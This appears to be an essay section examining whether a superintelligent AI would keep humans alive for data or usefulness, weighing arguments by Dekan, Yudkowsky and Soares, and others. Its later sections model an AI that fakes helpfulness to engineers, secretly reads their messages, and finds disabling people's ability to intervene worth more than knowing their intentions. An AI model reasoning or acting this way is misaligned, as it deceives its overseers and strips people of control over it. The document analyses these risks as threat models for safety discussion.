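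For some questions, the AI would need to study only a small number of people. Suppose it wants to estimate what share of people would fight if it threatened them, and the true share is one half. An estimate from n randomly chosen people would typically be off by about 0.5/√n, which is called the standard error. That is half a percentage point with 10,000 people and a twentieth of a percentage point with a million. With all eight billion people, the error would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but few decisions could depend on that improvement.

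Whole societies are harder to sample, since humanity is only one example of a civilisation. But an AI that wanted more examples could simulate them. The post *Our Reality*, which argues that our world is probably such a simulation, describes an AI that runs a vast number of histories to learn what kinds of rivals evolved life tends to create. The AI would probably leave out most of the detail to save computing power. If simplified histories are good enough for this purpose, the AI doesn't need the original people.

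In *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan argues that no simplified model of humanity can replace humanity itself. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but the shortest program that reproduces a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. Dekan thinks a human life may be similarly impossible to compress.

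He also thinks small differences could make people impossible to predict in the long run. Predicting the ninth collision of balls on a billiard table, he says, requires including the gravity of a person standing beside it. A model of society might similarly miss a minor invention or cultural change that later mattered a great deal. He concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep people alive and observe them.

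Dekan's argument assumes an AI that values knowledge very highly. He suggests that a superintelligence would already have achieved most of its instrumental goals, so it might want to learn. But an AI whose final goal was to calculate pi would have no reason to take up a new goal after achieving its instrumental ones, because it could keep calculating digits.

Even an AI that did want to learn might not choose to study people. One commenter objects that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so by the same reasoning the AI should turn people into computers. Dekan answers that the AI would prefer to study something more complex. But a record of coin tosses is about as complex as any data of the same length, and hardly anyone wants to study one. The commenter adds that things designed to be interesting would be more rewarding to study than whatever already exists.

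An error in an indifferent AI's model of people matters to it only if correcting the error would change a decision. Dekan accepts that a rough model may be enough for routine tasks, but he worries that it would miss rare events. That risk is a good reason to keep observing people while they can still interfere. Once they can't, an unexpected cultural change among them wouldn't harm the AI. And if people are as unpredictable as the billiard balls, keeping them alive would let the AI observe their behavior but not predict it.

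Another commenter on Dekan's post thinks the AI would need some real people to check its simulations against. Once the simulations were accurate, it could do without the people, and once it had all the data it wanted, it could switch the simulations off too. Dekan doubts that a simulation of humanity could ever be accurate enough. Even if he is right, the AI could keep a few thousand people for comparison instead of all eight billion.

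An AI that needed current knowledge of people wouldn't have to treat them well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people in this position to chickens. Humans have no better way of producing eggs, so they keep chickens alive, but often in terrible conditions because that is cheaper. They have also bred some chickens that grow too heavy to walk. An AI that valued people only as data might likewise confine them, breed them or expose them to danger to see how they reacted. Another page on the site, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, concludes that it would be horrible for people if an AI valued them as historical relics.

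Dekan raises the concern that a simulation detailed enough to predict people might itself be conscious, and that switching it off would then amount to killing. This concern might lead to better treatment, but it would restrain only an AI that cared about the beings it simulated.

### Whether people would be useful in other ways

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Others have since suggested that AI would need human creativity, or would keep people in reserve to build new machines if all existing ones failed.

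In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the general idea that an AI would keep people because they are useful. A human-AI team plays chess better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and doctors who work with an AI often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many different AI minds, which would disagree more usefully than people and use less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think supporters of such ideas usually start from an outcome they like and then look for a reason an AI would want it.

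Their argument is strongest for an AI that can build whatever it needs. Skill at chess and diagnosis doesn't show that an AI can maintain a power station without people. Until it can, it has a practical reason to keep the staff. That reason would disappear when robots could do the work.

Comparative advantage, a theory from economics, might give people a more lasting role. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes the AI can't replace people with a better trading partner, and that trade may not pay people enough to live on. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which people would have employed all the horses, but it no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

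Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a more hopeful proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. If AI systems and people relied on the same laws, the AI systems might let people keep their property, much as younger workers let retired people keep theirs. This could work if many AI systems needed those laws to deal with one another. But an AI much smarter than people could respect their property rights and still persuade them to sell everything they owned on bad terms.

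Examples from nature suggest other ways powerful and weaker parties can coexist. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, possibly because the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People protect bees, which pollinate crops, and mostly stay away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. On this view, an AI might similarly cooperate with people, or avoid them because fighting would take more effort. Greater capability would make it easier to avoid people or work with them, as well as to kill them.

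These examples show that a large difference in power doesn't always end in extermination. But people, unlike jellyfish, might be able to build a rival to the more powerful side. Humans have also destroyed many species as a side effect of clearing land for other uses. Soares points out that an AI could kill people without attacking them, since enclosing the sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth.

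Both cooperation and avoidance would require some current knowledge of people. An AI that trades with people needs to know what they will accept this month, and one that wants to keep away from them needs to know where they are. In both cases, the AI needs the information because it has decided to coexist with people, so the need can't explain why it would make that decision.

### Whether the need restrains the AI

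The need for information can delay an AI's actions. In the original 10-or-100 example, with a 50% chance of intervention, knowing what people would do is worth 5 units. The agent should therefore wait for the answer if waiting loses it less than that, and it stays within its allotment until then. But half of the time, it will learn that it can take the machines safely. When intervention is more than 90% likely, information can only make the agent more likely to take them.

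The need could also lead the AI to cooperate with people, or at least appear to. Engineers probably talk more openly to a helpful AI and give it access to more of their files. They would benefit from its help, and the arrangement might last for years. But the AI would have no reason to keep helping once it had learned enough, or once it could learn the same things by secretly reading their messages.

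Surveillance would still leave people able to intervene, and the AI might prefer to remove that ability, since it is the source of the uncertainty. In the example, at p = 0.9, knowing what people would do is worth 9 units. Removing their ability to intervene is worth 90, because it would raise the agent's expected payoff from 10 units to 100. For any lower value of p above zero, removing that ability is also worth ten times as much as knowing what people would do.

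The difference grows as people lose power. If intervention destroys half the larger gain and happens half the time, the agent has no use for information about whether people will intervene, but it would still gain 25 units by making intervention impossible. People this weak cannot deter the agent, but they can still reduce its gains, which gives it a reason to disable them.

An attempt to disable people could fail, and it might provoke the intervention the AI wanted to prevent. This risk could deter an AI for a long time while people can readily stop it. But the deterrent depends on people's power and the AI's doubts about whether it would succeed. Better information about people would help the AI resolve those doubts and could reveal when an attempt was likely to work.

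An AI might also hold back because of its goals or design. Grace gives the example of someone who mainly wants to win her current timed chess game, and who shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. An AI whose goal will soon be complete may likewise have little reason to disable anyone. Grace also imagines AI systems that try to make a supermarket chain profitable by planning and forecasting like a competent manager, without searching for every possible way to raise profits. Such a system might need to know a lot about the chain's customers but never consider acting against them.
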